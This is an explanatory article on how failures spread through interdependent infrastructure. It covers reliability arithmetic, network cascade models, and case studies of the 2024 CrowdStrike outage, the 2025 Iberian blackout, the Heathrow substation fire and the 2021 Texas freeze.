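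Halting progress would be a poor remedy even if it were possible. A society that froze its technology today would keep today's yearly risk, and that constant risk would eventually lead to collapse. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Their result concerns existential risk in general and assumes that growth brings safety technology or a willingness to pay for it. Even so, it is a good reason to read Manheim's argument as being about which technologies to build, not whether to build any.

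### Replies and later uses

Later writers seem to have borrowed the idea more often than they have tested it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, lists Manheim's paper among the critical discussions of Bostrom's remedies. He argues that treating invention as random draws is too crude, because technologies build on one another in ways that experts could map. With a good enough map, people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Manheim already replaces the random draws with a landscape, but the danger he describes would be harder to map because it lies in combinations of technologies, and 100 harmless technologies form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

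Other authors use similar ideas under other names. *Climate Endgame*, a study of worst-case climate change, defines "societal fragility" as the potential for smaller damages to spiral into global catastrophe. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that the global system itself produces. Neither implies that collapse is inevitable. A Chinese-language essay on the website Swarma cites Manheim's paper for the similarly modest point that the networks behind modern prosperity also bring new risks.

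*Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a reference page on an effective altruism forum, quotes the hypothesis in full and links it to the idea of a polycrisis, in which crises in several global systems become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. It also gives a weaker version, in which collapse is avoidable but may deserve as much concern as extinction, partly because rebuilding could be so hard. This version depends only on a real chance that an ordinary failure will spread much further than the people who run the systems expect, and not on any assumption about p(t) over an unlimited future.

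## How does a small failure spread?

One failure can stop many systems at once when they all depend on the part that failed, or it can spread from one system to the next. The arithmetic is simplest for a single system with no spares.

### When every part has to work

Suppose a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails in a given year with probability Fᵢ. If the parts fail independently, the chance that they all survive the year is the product of their separate chances of surviving. The chance that the system fails is therefore

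P = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

Manheim begins with this formula. If a machine needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the machine's chance of breaking down that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. It therefore breaks down about once a decade, even though its parts last a thousand years on average. With 1,000 such parts, the yearly chance of a breakdown is about 63%.

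The usual remedy is to give every part a duplicate, so that a pair counts as lost only if both copies fail in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, and the system of 100 pairs has about a 0.01% chance of failing each year.

Now suppose that 5% of failures hit both copies at once, because they share a power supply, a software bug or a careless technician. Engineers call this share the beta factor. Each pair then has a 0.005% chance a year of failing from a shared cause, about 50 times the chance that both copies fail independently. The system's yearly risk rises to about 0.5%.

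| Design | Yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One of each part | 9.5% |
| Two of each, all failures independent | 0.01% |
| Two of each, 5% of failures shared | 0.51% |
| Three of each, 5% of failures shared by all three | 0.50% |
| Two of each, 1% of failures shared | 0.11% |

Duplication still reduces the risk a lot, from 9.5% to 0.5%. But an engineer who assumed independence would expect both copies to fail together once in 10,000 years, when they would actually do so about every 200. A third copy makes almost no difference, while reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% cuts the risk by almost four-fifths. Faster repair makes it less likely that both copies are down at once by coincidence, but it wouldn't close the gap either, because a shared fault takes out both before anyone can start repairing.

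The 5% is only an illustration. Real values are hard to estimate because shared failures are rare and buyers often can't see what their suppliers have in common. Manheim gives the example of carmakers that had tried to reduce risks in their supply chains. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought from it. He also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12% to 13% of direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

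### Shared causes and chains

The paint suppliers suffered a common-cause failure. In a cascade, each failure causes the next. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the second thing would still have failed if its connection to the first had been cut. In the invented town of Brinley, the card tills and the water pumps both stopped because the phone masts had lost power. Separating the tills from the pumps would have saved neither, so their failures had a common cause. The pump failure then started a cascade in which the water tower emptied and the hospital ran out of water as a result. A tank at the hospital would have interrupted this cascade but would not have kept the tills working.

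Which protections are worth buying depends on whether systems fail from a common cause or in a cascade. A town needs an alternative that works differently, such as cash or a hand pump, to cope with a common cause. It can also protect itself from a cascade by delaying the spread or putting a barrier between one system and the next.

Cascades are unusually easy to see in software because programmers write down what each program needs. *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* (Niu, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) maps 2,030 packages in Bioconductor, a collection of software for analysing biological data, and the 9,496 dependencies among them. The study then cuts a single dependency, that of the package rtracklayer on the package GenomicAlignments. Under a strict rule that a package fails if it loses any one of its inputs, 442 packages failed, more than a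 fifth of the collection.

"Failed" here means that nobody could install or rebuild the package, so copies already in use would keep running. The calculation assumes that nobody repairs or replaces anything, so 442 is closer to a worst case than a forecast. When Niu and colleagues let the remaining inputs substitute for a missing one, losses fell. How far a failure spreads therefore depends on both the number of connections and whether substitutes exist.

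Before a failure, a planner could learn most of what a system relies on and still have little idea which link matters most. In tests on 1,620 artificial networks, tracing backwards from about 7% of the final products was enough, on average, to find 90% of the original sources. Reliably ranking the links by how many sources and products they connected required tracing about 88% of the products.

### Two networks that need each other

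Harm in the Bioconductor example flows one way, from a package to those that use it. Harm can also go round in a circle. For instance, power stations may need a communications network for control signals, while the communications network needs electricity. The best-known model of this situation comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. It works as follows:

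1. Networks A and B have the same number of nodes, linked at random within each network. Every node in A has a partner in B, and neither works without the other.
2. A node also needs to belong to the main connected cluster of its own network. Any node that loses touch with the cluster stops working.
3. A random share of the nodes in A fails, taking their partners in B with them.
4. The losses break A into a main cluster and some fragments. The fragments stop, and so do their partners in B. This breaks up B, whose fragments take down more of A, and so on until a round passes with no new failures.

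A single random network with an average of k links per node keeps a large working cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. Buldyrev and colleagues derive a higher threshold of 2.4554/k for two interdependent networks. If k is 4, the single network collapses after losing 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses after losing 39%.

The collapse is also abrupt. Their equations give these results for very large networks with four links per node:

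| Round | Still working if 35% fail at the start | Still working if 40% fail at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% |
| 11 | 46% | 25% |
| 13 | 46% | 18% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

An initial loss of 35% leaves almost half of both networks working, but an initial loss of 40% leaves nothing. In the second case, the damage slows to about 1.5 percentage points a round midway through the cascade, so an operator might reasonably think the worst was over. A single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as the initial damage grows, whereas the pair has 31% of its nodes working just below the collapse threshold and none just above it. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) attributes the difference to feedback in interdependent systems, where each failure triggers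 a larger number of further failures as the damage builds up.

In the paired model, networks with a few highly connected hubs withstand random failures less well than networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of links. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. This contradicts familiar design advice based on single networks, where hubs give good protection because a random failure will usually hit something less important.

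Experimenters have since produced this kind of collapse in layered superconductors, according to *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, so the mechanism is physically real. Models have given conflicting answers about whether power grids and phone networks behave the same way.

### When connections help

In the model above, the links between the two networks can only do harm. Real operators build such links because they are useful, and adding those benefits to the model changes the results.

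Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled networks that share load. Each node has a limited capacity, and when it is overloaded it sheds its load to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. They joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes linked to the other network. As that share rose from almost nothing to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade that overwhelmed more than half of one network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed the excess. With more links, the risk rose again, because cascades could spread more easily from the other network and the extra links added to the total load in the system. Tests on a pair of real power grids in the southeastern United States, joined by only eight lines, gave similar results.

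However, adding links slightly increased the size of the largest cascades across both networks combined. Each owner could make its own network safer while making the combined system slightly more dangerous. The owners might also disagree about how many links to have. In one simulation with unequal networks, the one with less capacity did best with links on about 5% of its nodes, and its larger neighbour did best with links on about 30%.

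Brummitt and colleagues also found that a network could minimise its small cascades by cutting itself off, but this made large ones more likely. They compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which leaves more vegetation for a big one to burn. The finding supports part of Manheim's worry about rare failures, at least in a model.

When a power line fails, the current shifts to every remaining path, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. In that model, by contrast, load spills over to the nearest neighbour. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this difference matters by simulating random failures and deliberate attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each one, they compared the loss of connections to generators, a measure based only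 on the network's layout, with the size of the blackout in a model that included the flow of power.

On average, the two measures showed similar trends, but for individual events the correlation was only 0.477, so the layout explained less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. For random failures alone, the correlation was 0.210. Many disturbances that cut fewer than 10% of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts, so a model based on layout alone can underestimate the risk as well as overestimate it.

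*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) is the most direct test of the paired model. In it, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues coupled a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a communications network and knocked out 5% of the nodes at random. Under rules like those of Buldyrev and colleagues, every increase in coupling made the outcome worse. They then added the flow of electricity to the model and let the communications network detect overloads and adjust supply or demand before more lines failed. With these additions, more coupling made the grid sturdier, even when a local power failure could knock out the communications equipment nearby.

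Coupling did harm in only one of the more realistic versions, where generators and customers lost power the moment their communications link failed. Korkali and colleagues regard that design as well outside normal industry practice. Brinley's pumps likewise stop when they lose contact with their control software. If they had kept running at their last setting, the connection would have helped on ordinary days and the town would have lost much less in the storm.

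All these results come from simulations, so they don't show how often real infrastructure has the bad design. But they weaken the general claim that more connection means more fragility. Fragility depends more on what a component does when its connection fails, and how long it can keep working without it, than on the amount of connection.

### Too little time to step in

Tight coupling means a connection with so little slack that trouble in one part reaches another before anyone can intervene. Whether trouble spreads depends on how long the repair takes compared with how long the slack lasts. If a flour mill breaks down and takes two days to repair, a bakery with three days' flour loses nothing, but a bakery with half a day's flour has to close.

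In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and ships, the sociologist Charles Perrow traced accidents to two properties of a system. One is tight coupling. The other is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see at the time. People can usually cope with a system that has only one of these properties. A university is complicated, but a problem in one department can wait. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but when it stops everybody can see where. In a system with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into a failure that nobody understands until it is too late to act. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, not because they are common.

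On this view, extra safety devices are an uncertain remedy, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need people drilled to obey a central plan quickly, and an organisation can't easily have both.

Other researchers answered that aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres seem to run complex and tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents. They credited training, constant checking and a habit of letting junior staff halt an operation. The dispute is hard to settle because neither complexity nor coupling has an agreed scale, and people who know that a system has had an accident are likely to rate it higher on both.

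Manheim argues that even a well-tested system can be fragile to faults that nobody planned for. A hospital that expects power cuts might keep two generators in its basement and test both every month without a failure. If a river then floods the basement, the water could ruin both generators and the switchgear that connects them to the wards. The monthly tests are worthwhile, but they show only that the generators can handle a power cut in dry weather. More tests of the same kind would raise the managers' confidence without giving them any information about floods.

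### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sells Falcon, a program that checks customers' computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. From there it can monitor almost everything a computer does, but a crash in the kernel brings down the whole machine.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a feature for detecting a new type of attack. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the test data and the first detection rules all had a wildcard in the 21st position, meaning "accept anything", so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The feature passed a stress test in March, and four sets of rules sent out in March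 and April worked normally.

On 19 July the company sent out a rule that did set a condition for the 21st value. A checking program approved the rule because it was also written to expect 21 values from the sensor. When the sensors tried to read the missing value, they read a part of the computer's memory that they shouldn't have, which crashed Windows.

Each of the company's tests made some sense, but they were designed for the faults it expected, and all had the same gap. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It treated detection rules as data rather than software, however, and released them without those stages, so a customer who had chosen an older version of the sensor could still receive the faulty rule.

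Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash, estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they were concentrated in organisations that run critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports that CrowdStrike counted 298 of the 500 largest US companies among its users.

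Several airlines grounded flights. Most of these airlines were back to normal after the weekend, but Delta had cancelled more than 5,500 flights by 22 July. Banks had trouble processing transactions, and some customers couldn't get into their accounts. Some hospitals noticed little effect, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). The outage also affected hospitals indirectly, because local emergency call centres were down.

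This began as a common-cause failure, in which millions of machines failed for the same reason without infecting one another. Keeping a standby computer for every important task would not have helped a company if the standbys were switched on and running the same sensor. For that fault, the shared fraction in the reliability table would be close to 100% instead of 5%. Cascades followed, as when the failure of a dispatch computer affected ambulances and hospitals.

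The total cost is uncertain. Engelsberg Ideas' *Infrastructure power*, an essay by the historian Mary Bridges, puts the losses at more than $5 billion but gives no source for the figure. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* notes that a separate fault hit Microsoft's Azure cloud service the day before, so some counts of the disruption may include both.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair machines that had already crashed. The sensor starts early when a computer boots, so an affected machine could crash again before it could download the corrected file. Some machines managed to download it after several restarts. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that the remedy for the others was to start the computer in safe mode, which leaves out most added software, and delete the faulty file.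 This isn't difficult, but the usual tools for managing computers remotely work only when the computer is running, so somebody often had to go to the machine. If each of the 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand years of full-time work.

Automated repair methods became available on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because it covers all the company's Windows sensors, including any that never crashed.

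Several things limited the damage. CrowdStrike found the fault quickly, and because it had caused the fault itself, no attacker was working against the repair. Computers that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines, so organisations with a mixture of systems kept some of them running. CrowdStrike has since begun to release detection rules in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, and someone had noticed the crashes before the next stage, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

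Fallbacks mattered too. In Phoenix and Portland, the emergency dispatch computers failed, but 911 calls still came through and staff handled them by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, the 911 service itself had problems, so officials gave out other phone numbers. Both fallbacks depended on the telephone networks, which kept working even though some of their operators used CrowdStrike in their own offices.

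## Why does so much depend on constant electricity?

Telephone networks, shop tills, fridges, traffic lights and hospital wards all run on electricity, as do the pumps that move water and motor fuel. Power stations in turn need fuel deliveries, cooling water and control signals. But most of the services that rely on electricity stop within hours of losing it, and no other input is so widely shared or so hard to keep in reserve.

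### A balance that has to hold every second

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using, second by second. If they fall short, their generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. Generators can tolerate only a small drop before they disconnect to avoid damage, and each one that disconnects makes the shortage worse. To stop this, automatic switches cut off whole districts so that demand matches supply again.

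Storage provides limited protection against power cuts. Germany's pumped-storage reservoirs hold about 40 gigawatt-hours, less than an hour of the country's consumption. Battery capacity is growing quickly, and batteries react in a fraction of a second, but most can run for only a few hours at full power. Coal stockpiles, gas stores and dams hold far more energy, but it can be used only while the power stations and lines are working.

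### What stops, and when

The best-known official study of a long outage is by TAB, the German parliament's office of technology assessment. It describes a hypothetical power cut that covers several German states and lasts at least two weeks, and the Deutscher Bundestag published the full report in 2011. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 has since provided observations of the first few hours. In *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk to internet engineers, Beck Peccoz (2025) listed what went off immediately and what followed. In the table below, the first two rows are based mainly on that blackout and the rest on TAB's scenario.

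| Time without power | What stops |
|---|---|
| At once | Electric trains, lifts, traffic lights, card payments, most fuel pumps, home internet |
| 2 to 8 hours | Mobile data, then mobile calls, as the batteries in the masts run flat |
| About a day | Most pharmacies and doctors' surgeries close; dialysis centres and care homes have to move people out |
| Several days | Shops run out of food, cash is scarce, and water and sewage fail in many places |
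| End of the first week | Hospitals run short of fuel and medicines, and medical care largely breaks down |
| Second week | Local authorities can no longer meet basic needs without large-scale outside help |

TAB concluded that, in its scenario, it would be nearly impossible to prevent a collapse of all of society. Its experts built the scenario by working out what each sector needs, which is a good way to find dependencies but a poor way to predict what people will do about them.

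Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first six months, though the storm also wrecked homes and roads, so the power cut doesn't account for all of them. Society did not collapse, but Puerto Rico received ships, generators and repair crews from a mainland that still had electricity. A blackout across several large countries would leave fewer places able to send help.

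### Generators and the fuel to run them

During a power cut, hospitals, telephone exchanges and data centres run on batteries and then on diesel generators. A generator producing one megawatt burns roughly 250 litres of diesel an hour, so a hospital with an 18,000-litre tank can run one at full load for three days. After that it needs deliveries of 6,000 litres a day, which is a small part of one tanker load.

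Backup generators still depend on the grid for their fuel, because fuel depots and filling stations need electricity to pump. In a regional blackout, all the generators also need deliveries at the same time. In Iberia this problem appeared within hours. Beck Peccoz reported that closed filling stations and huge traffic jams made it impossible to refill the tanker lorry that was supposed to supply the generators.

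Mobile phone masts have less protection. In Portugal their batteries last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, and operators keep generators mainly for the masts they consider critical. An operator with 5,000 masts can't easily drive a generator to each one when the traffic lights are out.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

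The Iberian blackout is the best-documented recent example of a whole grid failing. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes an investigation by 49 experts from grid companies and regulators, led by two from operators that the blackout did not affect. Their final report, published in March 2026, describes the first blackout in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high. Most grid emergencies involve a shortage of power.

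Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. Too much reactive power in one place pushes the voltage up. A long, lightly loaded line produces reactive power, while a heavily loaded one absorbs it. Operators hold the voltage steady by having power stations supply or absorb reactive power, and by switching in shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb it.

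On the morning of the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* dates the two main episodes to 12:03 and 12:19 and attributes the first to a faulty inverter control (an inverter converts the output of solar panels into alternating current). The operators responded by cutting exports to France and switching more lines into service. This calmed the swings, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's own briefing, gives the sequence that followed:

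| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses of generation totalled about 2,000 MW. Spain was using 25,638 MW at the time, according to Digital Substation, so losing the supply for about 8% of demand was enough to shut down the rest.

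Each of these plants had been absorbing reactive power. When one disconnected, it stopped doing so, the voltage rose further, and the next plant disconnected to protect itself. Several features of the Spanish grid made this worse:

- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little room below the level at which generators disconnect.
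- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Suppose such a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW. If its output drops to 50 MW it absorbs only 10, even when the local voltage is already too high.
- Some conventional power stations, which were supposed to help control the voltage, did less than the rules required. They paid no penalty for this.
- Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some of them during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use.

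The automatic defences worked as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of supply. As the frequency fell, switches cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. The voltage was already too high, however, and cutting off customers in that state lightens the load on the lines and can push the voltage higher still. The panel found that these defences could not stop the blackout because it was driven by overvoltage.

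Grid incidents can develop faster than the official scale for grading them allows for. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) records that the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, so the surge that helped bring down the grid did not count as a violation.

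Portugal lost no generators until 12:33:18, but it lost power moments later because its grid was connected to Spain's. The rest of Europe was also connected to Spain's grid, but the lines through France disconnected automatically and the disturbance barely spread further. Automatic disconnections like this can interrupt a cascade.

### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, since their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, operators carry out a "black start", beginning with the few plants that can start alone. These are usually hydroelectric plants, where opening a valve lets water turn the turbine. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, explains that other plants and areas then rejoin gradually, in a sequence that must keep generation and demand balanced throughout.

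Each step of restarting a grid can go wrong. A district that normally uses 10 MW may draw 15 MW when its power returns, because every fridge and water heater switches on together. On a small restarted network with only 100 MW of generation, an extra 5 MW matters. Live lines carrying little or no load also raise the voltage. Operators therefore build several islands of supply, steady each one, and match their frequencies before joining them.

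Spain and Portugal also had help from France and Morocco, which still had power. Operators re-energised lines from both within about half an hour. According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), there were eight restart islands by 15:30, and the main grid was back at 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, notes that 55% of the Spanish supply had returned by 22:55.

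The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, called this recovery "swift and effective". According to González, the regulator also found that nobody had fully tested the restart process and that some power stations in the plan were unavailable when operators needed them, though other plants took their place. Heise online adds that some black-start units failed to start and that several local distribution companies had trouble communicating with major grid users.

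Restoring power in twelve to sixteen hours was possible because the blackout left most of the equipment undamaged. If a disaster destroys large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks, a black start won't restore the parts of the grid that depend on them. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many of them to order for a particular site. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for them. Grid companies keep some spares and lend them to one another, so they can usually manage the loss of one or two. The main reason a blackout could last for months is that a disaster could destroy dozens at once.

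### What the blackout cost

An analysis published by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, found that at the peak of the disruption more than half of mobile users across large parts of Spain had no signal, compared with under 0.5% before the blackout. Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025) reported that callers in Portugal had great difficulty reaching the emergency number from fixed lines, but that the number remained available wherever at least one mobile network was working.

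During the Iberian blackout, the core of the internet held up better than people's access to it. *SPARC* (2026), a study of links between the grid and the internet, notes that data centres stayed on with backup power while traffic at four major Iberian exchange points fell by 33% to 70%. The disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola that routed their traffic through Iberia. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a separate power failure inside one major data centre shortly afterwards, which disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout had.

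The effect of the 2025 Iberian blackout on deaths is harder to establish. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Makeshift sources of heat, light or power, such as candles and generators, caused four of the eight. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) looked for indirect deaths by using data from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300). Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week.

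One explanation is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, and another is chance. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, but the interval included zero. That was the twelfth-highest three-day excess among 162 comparable days, so an excess that large occurs about one day in fourteen without a blackout. The blackout probably killed more people than the official count, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. The weather was also mild. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths.

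Estimates of the economic cost are rough too. Spain's main employers' federation quickly put the loss at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP. A full day's output is about 0.27% of GDP, so the estimate implies that Spain permanently lost a little over a third of a day's output. This is plausible for a blackout that began at lunchtime, since firms can make up some of the lost work later. Individual losses could still be large. The oil company Repsol is suing the grid operator and three electricity distributors for €120 million over damage at five industrial sites, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026).

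### The argument over blame

There is broad agreement on how the grid failed but much less on who should have prevented it. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause and declined to assign responsibility. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that a series of circumstances went far beyond the usual safety standard, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component.

The utilities blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) quotes the head of their trade association, who accused the operator of running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large rotating machines that help steady voltage) despite repeated warnings. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives this view some technical support. It notes that one voltage-controlling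 generator became unavailable the night before and was not replaced, and that staff made more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning. Two utilities with a stake in who is blamed, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, but these facts can be checked.

Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* reported in April 2026 that the regulator, the CNMC, had opened proceedings against both the operator and over 19 power plants. By 3 December the CNMC had worked out the first fines, all for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The more serious cases were still open.

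Wind and solar plants did too little to steady the voltage, largely because Spanish rules told them to operate at a fixed ratio. The panel recommends that they control voltage actively, which existing equipment can already do. The blackout is therefore good evidence against operating the plants at a fixed ratio, but it gives little reason to have fewer of them.

### One transformer and an airport

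A fault in one part of a transformer led to the fire that closed Heathrow airport in March 2025. The transformer, at the North Hyde substation in west London, caught fire late on 20 March, and the substation soon lost all supply. The official review, which Britain's National Energy System Operator published in July 2025, traced the fire to a bushing, an insulated part that carries the current into the transformer, and concluded that moisture had most likely got in. An oil sample had shown raised moisture in 2018. National Grid's procedures called for replacing the part, but the company had not done so.

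About 70,000 homes and businesses lost power, and most had it back within hours. Heathrow stayed closed for most of the next day, which disrupted more than 270,000 passengers' journeys.

Heathrow had three separate connections to the grid, and the other two were still working. But its internal network was laid out so that losing one connection cut power to some systems the airport couldn't operate without. Staff could feed those systems from the other connections, but rewiring the network and restarting everything safely took many hours, which was too long for a plane due to land at six in the morning.

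The review also found that network companies generally don't know which of their customers count as critical national infrastructure, which is Brinley's opacity problem on the supplier's side. An engineer deciding which old bushing to replace first therefore had no particular reason to consider the airport.

### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, extreme cold hit several systems at once, and the problems in each then made the others worse. Weather played no real part in Spain. The main source on Texas is the November 2021 report of a joint inquiry by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

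The cold drove up demand, because many Texan homes have electric heating. It also froze instruments, pipes and wind turbine blades at power stations. Gas wells and processing plants froze too, so gas-fired stations ran short of fuel. Frozen equipment caused about 44% of the failures at power stations, and fuel problems caused about 31%. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency dropped so low that generators would have started to disconnect if it had stayed there for nine minutes. It recovered after a little over four minutes, because the grid operator had ordered utilities to cut off customers.

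Some of those customers were gas producers. Few had registered their sites as critical, so utilities cut power to equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which reduced the power supply further. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of circular dependence. In Texas, completing the paperwork to register critical sites would have removed part of the loop.

The operator had planned to rotate the cuts so nobody would be without power for long. But at the worst point it was cutting 20,000 MW, and utilities had too few circuits left to rotate. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Water systems froze or lost pressure, and around 14 million people had to boil their tap water or had none. The state health department counted 246 deaths, mostly from hypothermia.

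Texas lost a smaller share of its supply than Iberia but had far more confirmed deaths. Its outages lasted longer and came when people needed heat to survive. The number of megawatts lost is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Texas has few connections to other regions. More connections could have brought in more power, but its neighbours were also short of power during the storm.

### Most power cuts are short

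Events like these are rare in rich countries. The average German customer loses about 12 minutes of supply a year, so the power is on more than 99.99% of the time. Clean Energy Wire's guide to energy emergencies reports that the German network regulator considers a large blackout extremely unlikely, citing the grid's multiple backups and regularly tested safety mechanisms.

But a grid with an excellent record can still face most of its risk from an event that isn't in the record. The yearly average leaves out cuts from exceptional events such as major storms, and it can't include a national blackout that hasn't happened. One ten-hour blackout every 25 years would add 24 minutes a year to the average, twice as much as all the ordinary cuts combined.

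People also cope better than a list of failed services would suggest. In 1998 central Auckland lost most of its power for about five weeks when its main supply cables failed. Firms hired generators, moved staff to the suburbs or sent them home to work, and the city carried on. During the Iberian blackout, many people walked home, paid in cash and listened to battery radios. Such improvisation relies on something nearby that still works. Auckland's suburbs still had electricity, and the Iberian blackout ended before most people ran out of food or cash.

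### Does reliability make people less prepared?

The German interior ministry's 2009 strategy for critical infrastructure describes a "vulnerability paradox", in which the more dependable a service becomes, the harder any failure hits. This is partly because people have less reason to pay for a backup when the service rarely fails. Suppose a café loses £400 for each day without power, and a generator costs £150 a year to own. If the power fails for three days a year, the generator saves £1,200 a year. If it fails for one day in ten years, the generator saves an average of £40 a year, which is less than it costs, so a sensible owner doesn't buy one. Every other café on the street makes the same calculation, so they all close when the rare blackout arrives.

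Habit may add to this. Staff who have always had the computer system don't learn to work without it, and a manager who has never needed the generator in an outage may put off servicing it.

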